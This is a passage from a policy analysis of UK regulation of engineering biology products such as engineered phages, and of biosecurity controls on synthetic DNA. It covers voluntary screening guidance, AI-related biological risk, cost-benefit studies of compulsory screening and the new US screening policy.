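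Willetts told MPs in July 2026 that companies need help with what these terms mean in practice. He gave the example of an organism that dies on contact with the atmosphere, but did not say whether using it would count as contained use. It could, because sensitivity to air could be a biological barrier under the definition. But a regulator would need to know how quickly the organism dies, whether a few cells might survive, whether it could pass its modified genes to other microbes before dying, and where the company wanted to use it. In a factory, death in air would be a second safeguard if the tank leaked, but in a field it might be the only one, and the organism might survive in pockets of soil with little oxygen.

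A similar question arises with phages. If the company disabled a phage's ability to reproduce outside the factory, the argument for contained use would be stronger. But phages are useful partly because they multiply where they find their target bacteria, so this safeguard might make the treatment less effective.

When the office helps a company and a regulator to settle such a question, it is interpreting the law. "We are not there to change the legislation," Willetts said. Interpretation can be quick and may save a company from preparing for the wrong process, but it works only where the law is ambiguous.

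The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 is the basis of England's lighter rules for precision-bred crops, and it also covers animals. Developers no longer have to treat these plants and animals as genetically modified organisms. This required a change in the law, because the old rules depended on the technique scientists had used, and officials could not have achieved the same result by interpreting them generously.

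The Act does not cover microbes or phages. If one laboratory grew a phage repeatedly on *Salmonella* until a useful mutation appeared, and another made the same mutation with gene-editing tools, the two phages would be identical. Only the gene-edited one would count as genetically modified and need approval from Defra or the HSE. Parliament would have to change the law again to treat them alike. Changing the law takes longer than interpreting existing law, and the changes do not always last, as crop breeders in England have found with the SPS agreement.

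### The proposal to regulate products by their properties

The Regulatory Horizons Council wants to end such differences. In its January 2025 report, it recommended regulating engineering biology products according to their properties, including their likely benefits and hazards, from the earliest stages of development. The production method would matter only where it affected those properties.

The council argued that the first decision, which regulatory system a new product belongs to, is often the most important. A poor choice or a long delay can kill the product. Investors may also abandon a project because they expect it to face an onerous system, and this loss is hard to measure because the product never reaches a regulator. Several companies told the council that they avoided genetic modification even where it would make their products more competitive. They feared that campaigners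 would demand that the strict rules for deliberate release be applied, although the finished products would contain nothing living.

To make the idea work, the council proposed that companies give regulators a regularly updated dossier on each product, covering its expected benefits and hazards, likely markets and the rules that might hinder it. Regulators would rely more on standards and guidelines in the early stages, because these are easier to change than law.

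A company wants to know early which rules it will face, but the product's properties may not be clear until much later. The council proposes adapting the rules as knowledge improves, which is sensible but gives investors less certainty at the start. Its report deals mainly with products that are not alive when sold, and leaves living ones for further work. An engineered phage, which can multiply after sale, would probably be one of the hard cases still to be addressed.

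In *Governance of Engineering Biology* (April 2025), the UK government partially accepted the recommendation. It agreed that regulation based only on the underlying technology could stifle innovation. But it called a sweeping commitment to one overarching process "unworkable" because the uses and existing laws were too varied, and said it would consider changes one application at a time. It also wanted to keep the option of technology-wide rules for some risks, such as those from synthetic DNA.

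The council called the existing network welcome but possibly insufficient, and suggested as an alternative a broader one organised around products and markets. The government accepted in principle that regulators should learn more about upcoming products and work together more closely, but it declined to set up the broader network. It also said that any new arrangement would have to take account of the extra burden on regulators.

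That burden is a serious constraint. Eckford lists staff skills and money among the challenges in regulating new veterinary products. In the April 2025 Lords debate, Vallance called the Lords committee's report useful while the government was deciding how to allocate money in the spending review, as Parallel Parliament records. The sandbox fund has since paid for four posts on phages, but this money is temporary and covers only one class of products.

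The government has kept its more specific promises by publishing the network's members and opening the second round of the sandbox fund. Willetts says the regulators now co-ordinate as the Lords committee wanted. The government also promised that DSIT would work with the network and the office to pilot new ways of telling regulators about products in development. The phage sandbox may count as one such pilot, but there is no sign of a wider one or of the council's company dossiers.

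### General principles or specific regulators

At the July 2026 hearing, Onwurah complained that much regulation was like "whack-a-mole", with a new rule for each new problem, and called for general principles. For engineering biology, she suggested a rule against using dangerous vectors, the carriers that deliver genes or treatments into cells, though she doubted her wording. Willetts answered that the specific regulators lead, and that areas without a regulator were more of a problem in robotics. In engineering biology, he thought the office was most useful in helping companies understand principles already in legislation, such as contained use and deliberate release. Onwurah said she was still not quite clear.

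General principles would help most where a product has no obvious regulator, like the phage for raw meat. They would also give a start-up some idea of what to expect before it chooses a market, and could discourage regulators from asking for the same evidence in different forms.

Willetts's approach has advantages too. Specialist regulators understand the products they regulate and have legal duties that Parliament can hold them to. What counts as "dangerous" also depends on the setting. A patient with an untreatable infection may reasonably accept a risk that nobody would accept from a packet of chicken. And principles can confuse companies if nobody explains them. Willetts told MPs that the HSE only asks makers of factory robots to prove that their machines are safe. Many companies have come to believe that this means putting the robot in a cage, which the HSE does not require.

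A mixture of shared and separate assessment is probably best for the phage. Its ability to survive and spread in the environment is relevant to all three uses, so the regulators could agree on one set of questions about it and share the evidence. Whether the phage works, and how much risk its users should accept, will differ between a hospital, a farm and a meat factory, so those judgements are better left to the specialist regulators.

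## Biosecurity controls on synthetic DNA and AI-enabled risks

The regulators in the previous section assess whether a product is safe for the people, animals and environment exposed to it. Whether someone could misuse the materials and tools used to make it is a separate question. For example, the company with the engineered phage would probably order its extra gene from a supplier of synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA made to order by a machine. The MHRA would examine the finished phage closely, but would have little reason to ask how the supplier checks its other customers.

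The UK's usual approach of regulating uses does not work well against misuse, because it relies on companies to tell regulators what they are making. Someone who wanted to cause harm would not apply for approval or write one of the product dossiers that the Regulatory Horizons Council proposed. Controls on misuse therefore have to cover the materials and tools themselves, whatever purpose the customer gives. The government has kept open the option of controlling synthetic DNA in this way.

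### Who is responsible for preventing misuse

The UK's main biosecurity policy is the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, which covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The latest implementation report, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), came out in July, just before the change of prime minister. Several bodies share the work on misuse.

| Body | Role |
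| --- | --- |
| Cabinet Office | Co-ordinates the strategy, and has housed the AI Security Institute since July 2026 |
| DSIT until July 2026, presumably now BIST | Screening guidance and policy on responsible innovation |
| Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel | Outside experts who advise on that policy and on new risks |
| AI Security Institute | Tests the most advanced AI models, including what they can do in biology |
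| Home Office | Must receive notice from anyone who keeps or uses certain dangerous pathogens and toxins |
| HSE | Licenses work with certain animal pathogens and oversees contained use |
| Metropolitan Police | Takes reports of suspicious orders for synthetic DNA |

The advisory panel, chaired by Patrick Vallance, took on a second group of members in the year to July 2026. One member is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that has worked on DNA screening for several years. In October 2023, CLTR ran a workshop for DSIT on the difficulties of putting screening into practice, as Nelson and Rose describe in *Report launch*.

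The office has no stated biosecurity role. The government does not mention it in the implementation report, even in the section on responsible innovation in engineering biology. This is partly sensible, because the office deals only with companies that want approval. But its officials hear more than most about rules that slow companies down, and some of those rules may exist to prevent misuse.

### The screening guidance

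DSIT published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* on 8 October 2024, the day ministers launched the office. The guidance is on synthesis screening, in which a supplier checks who the customer is and whether the ordered sequence is dangerous. It is for companies that make or resell synthetic DNA and RNA, manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers (machines that let a laboratory make its own), and users of either product.

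When a start-up orders a gene, the supplier should collect the company's name and address, the name of an authorised buyer, and a statement of what the gene is for. It should also ask for at least one further piece of evidence, such as a VAT number, a publication record or the name of a biosafety officer. The supplier should keep this information and ask the customer to update it at least every 18 months.

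DSIT then expects the supplier to compare any ordered DNA or RNA sequence of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with known genetic sequences. The supplier looks for "sequences of concern", which contribute to disease or toxicity and whose closest match is a pathogen or toxin that the UK already controls. A sequence does not count if it also occurs in an unregulated organism. Dangerous and harmless microbes share many genes, so without this exception suppliers would spend much of their time on false alarms.

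A supplier may still fill an order that produces a match, because researchers need such sequences for vaccines and diagnostic tests. The supplier should tell the customer about the match, keep a record and check that the order is legitimate. For some pathogens, it should ask for proof that the customer has notified the Home Office or holds an HSE licence. If it still has doubts, it should report the order to the Metropolitan Police.

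Makers of benchtop synthesisers should sell only to users they have verified, build screening into the machines, and track machines that change owners. This is harder than checking an order, because the manufacturer may have no contact with the laboratory for years after the sale.

The guidance is voluntary, so suppliers face no penalty for ignoring it. Under separate laws, anyone who keeps certain pathogens, toxins or the DNA that encodes them without telling the Home Office can go to prison for up to five years, and the maximum sentence for making or holding a biological weapon is life. But a supplier does not appear to break any of these laws by failing to ask who its customer is. DSIT asks suppliers that follow the guidance to say so on their websites, which helps careful customers choose them but puts little pressure on other suppliers.

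### What officials say about AI and biological risk

In the July 2026 implementation report, the government says AI, better DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving more people the skills and knowledge to do high-risk research cheaply. It expects this to make accidental misuse more likely and to give hostile actors new opportunities to develop biological weapons. It also admits that the technology is changing faster than policy, which leaves gaps in oversight and regulation.

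The government does not estimate how much AI has increased the risk, but it does give examples of the benefits. A team at the University of Cambridge used AI to design a vaccine intended to work against whole families of viruses, and the UK Health Security Agency uses AI tools to predict which strains of bird flu might spread to people.

The AI Security Institute is the main official source of evidence on what AI models can do. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Trends Report, which the government lists among its work on AI and biology. The government planned to publish a second by July 2027 and use it to develop policy on the two fields together. The institute's tests can show whether a model gives useful help with a biological task, but not how many people would want that help for an attack or whether they could get the materials. DNA screening can restrict access to those materials,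 so it can reduce the risk from AI even if nobody finds a reliable way to make the models safe.

Most of the government's new effort since July has gone into defence. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative and an extra £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The initiative includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute up to £200 million in credits and model access, not cash. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the announcement did not include a director, site or start date.

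The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). This should limit the damage from a natural or deliberate outbreak, but it will not stop anyone from buying dangerous DNA. The lab will also work with the MHRA on how to regulate medicines designed by AI, one of the few cases where the government has linked its biosecurity work to product approval.

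### From guidance towards law

In the year before the July 2026 report, the government surveyed suppliers, users and others on uptake of the screening guidance. It said the findings would inform changes to its approach but gave no figures. This is a serious gap because the case for making screening compulsory depends heavily on how many suppliers already screen. If nearly all do, a law would mainly confirm existing practice, although it might still catch the few that don't screen, which matter most.

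The government gave itself the following 12 months to decide whether to put the screening guidance on a statutory footing and to work out options for legislation on wider recommendations in the strategy, including on dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities. (Dual-use research or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.) It promised to work out the legislative options "as soon as parliamentary time allows", which commits ministers to very little.

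In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that the new government was considering several options. Unnamed sources said ministers might introduce new biological weapons legislation or amend existing laws to require screening. Suppliers would have to establish that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities. The article also appeared in The Star as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

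The sources also said that ministers were considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions with large genetic datasets. This would be a separate control on the data that developers can use to train biological AI models. The government already has voluntary guidance for major holders of UK genomic data and is considering making that guidance statutory too. A government spokesperson told Bloomberg only that it was "actively weighing at all times what more may be needed".

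As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have decided to make screening compulsory or to have introduced a bill to do so. The break-up of DSIT may have made legislating harder, because a law covering both AI and DNA screening would now probably need the Cabinet Office and BIST to agree.

### Whether compulsory screening is worth the cost

The economic argument for compulsory screening is that a supplier pays for its own checks, but most of the benefit goes to the public. A supplier that skips them can be cheaper and faster than its competitors, and a person with bad intentions needs to find only one such supplier. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, argues that a uniform rule would make competition fairer and screening cheaper through economies of scale.

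In December 2025 CLTR published *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK*. Its main result, as AEI reports it, is that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent.

Any such figure depends on guesses about very rare disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that screening costs £10 million a year and that its only benefit is to make a £100 billion outbreak less likely. To reach a benefit-cost ratio of 3.5, screening would have to produce benefits of £35 million a year, which means cutting the annual chance of the outbreak by 0.035 percentage points, or about one in 2,900.

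| Cut in the annual chance of the outbreak | Benefit per £1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 percentage points | £1 |
| 0.035 percentage points | £3.50 |
| 0.1 percentage points | £10 |

Nobody can measure a probability that small, and experts could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of ten. The cost of the outbreak is almost as uncertain, and if it were £1 trillion, every figure in the right-hand column would be ten times higher. The £3.50 is therefore best taken as evidence that screening can pay for itself under plausible assumptions, but it is too imprecise to show that screening is better value than alternatives such as more wastewater monitoring.

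A law also has to be judged by what it adds to the screening that suppliers already do voluntarily. This added benefit could be a small part of the total benefit of screening. But a would-be attacker has most to gain from suppliers that don't screen, so requiring the last few to do so might matter more than their market share suggests.

The government's reply to the study was non-committal. In *Genetics*, a written parliamentary answer from February 2026, Vallance (2026) said that CLTR had presented its analysis to DSIT and the advisory panel in January. He agreed that synthetic nucleic acids were a core building block of the bioeconomy, but did not say whether the government accepted the £3.50 figure. He said DSIT would keep monitoring uptake of the voluntary guidance.

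*Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (Zakaria, Franchi and colleagues, 2026), a similar study for the research institute RAND Europe, compares three policies: voluntary guidance, a condition attached to research funding, and mandatory rules across the EU. Besides the reduction in risk, it considers the effects on research and innovation and on market fragmentation, which adds costs for suppliers that have to follow different rules in each country.

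The two studies are not entirely independent. Richard Bruns is an author of both the RAND report and the annexes to CLTR's study, which Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, includes in a list of publications. Sentinel Bio, which commissioned the RAND report, funds work on biosecurity and campaigns for wider screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which include getting more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Agreement between the two studies would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent ones, though these links don't make the analysis wrong.

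RAND's middle option, a funding condition, would be fairly easy for the UK to adopt. The government could require researchers with public grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. This would not need a new offence or inspectorate, and suppliers would have a commercial reason to comply. But it would not cover privately funded start-ups or people working alone without a grant, and people working alone are a large part of the worry about AI.

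Compulsory screening would probably burden small suppliers most, because much of the cost is fixed. A compliance system costing £50,000 a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a supplier with sales of £50 million, but 5% from one with sales of £1 million. AEI replies that free, open-source screening tools have made compliance much cheaper. That is true of the software, but people still have to review the matches, which is often the expensive part. AEI expects AI to reduce the need for human review.

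Small customers could have difficulties too. A new company may have no publications, biosafety officer or VAT registration, so it may look more suspicious than a university. A statutory scheme would need another way for such companies to show they are legitimate.

### The limits of acting alone

British laboratories can order DNA from abroad, so a law that covered only UK suppliers would leave a gap and put those suppliers at a disadvantage. The law could also cover foreign companies that sell to British customers, but the UK would find it hard to inspect them. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that uptake of screening is uneven around the world and that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

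The United States has gone further than the UK. On 5 November 2026 it published a national policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesisers from officially approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, includes the reactions of several American specialists.

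Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST, the standards agency in charge, would have the money to do the job in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but found some of its wording vague. He noted that it applies only to people with federal funding, and hoped that suppliers would end up screening everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that synthesis is only one way to alter DNA. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whatever its cause.

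The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, wants Congress to extend DNA screening from federal grantees to everyone else. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the legislative text already exists.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may also lead companies abroad to adopt screening, without any treaty, to keep access to the US market. A British supplier that did so would already be paying for most of the checks that a similar British law would require. If the two sets of rules differed, it would have to run two systems.

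This weakens the objection to acting alone and strengthens the case for copying as much as possible from other countries. The UK and the EU have held a technical exchange that covered screening, and the government says it wants to align its approach with its partners "where appropriate".

### Faster approvals and stricter screening

Faster approval and stricter screening conflict less than they might seem to, because screening happens when a company orders DNA, often years before it asks a regulator to approve a product. A day's delay to one order hardly matters when the assessment takes nine months or more. Delays could add up for a laboratory that orders new DNA every week, but suppliers can reuse customer records, and most orders for harmless sequences should not need human review.

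The conflicts are over staff and powers. The Health and Safety Executive licenses work with dangerous animal pathogens and oversees the contained use of genetically modified organisms by ordinary engineering biology companies, so pressure to speed up one job could take staff away from the other. The planned Regulating for Growth Bill could also create risks if it let regulators suspend rules that help prevent misuse. Even if a company in a regulatory sandbox is trustworthy, relaxed controls on its materials could help someone who stole them. Ministers could address this by excluding such rules from the new power.

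There is some evidence that clear safeguards help the industry. Hopkins says screening has gained political momentum in the US partly because the industry supports codified requirements. Suppliers that already screen want their competitors to bear the same costs. But established suppliers may also support rules that keep newcomers out, and Hopkins treats regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, as one of the main risks. AEI thinks uniform standards would prevent this. They probably would if they specified what screening must achieve and let suppliers choose their tools, but not if they required a particular company's product.

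The industry also has an interest in preventing the misuse of synthetic DNA. British attitudes to genetic modification already keep some products off the market, and one serious incident could lead to much blunter rules than those now under discussion.

If ministers legislate, the office would be well placed to test draft rules with start-ups and small suppliers before they take effect, though there is no sign that ministers have asked it to. It could check, for example, whether a legitimate new firm would be able to buy synthetic DNA.
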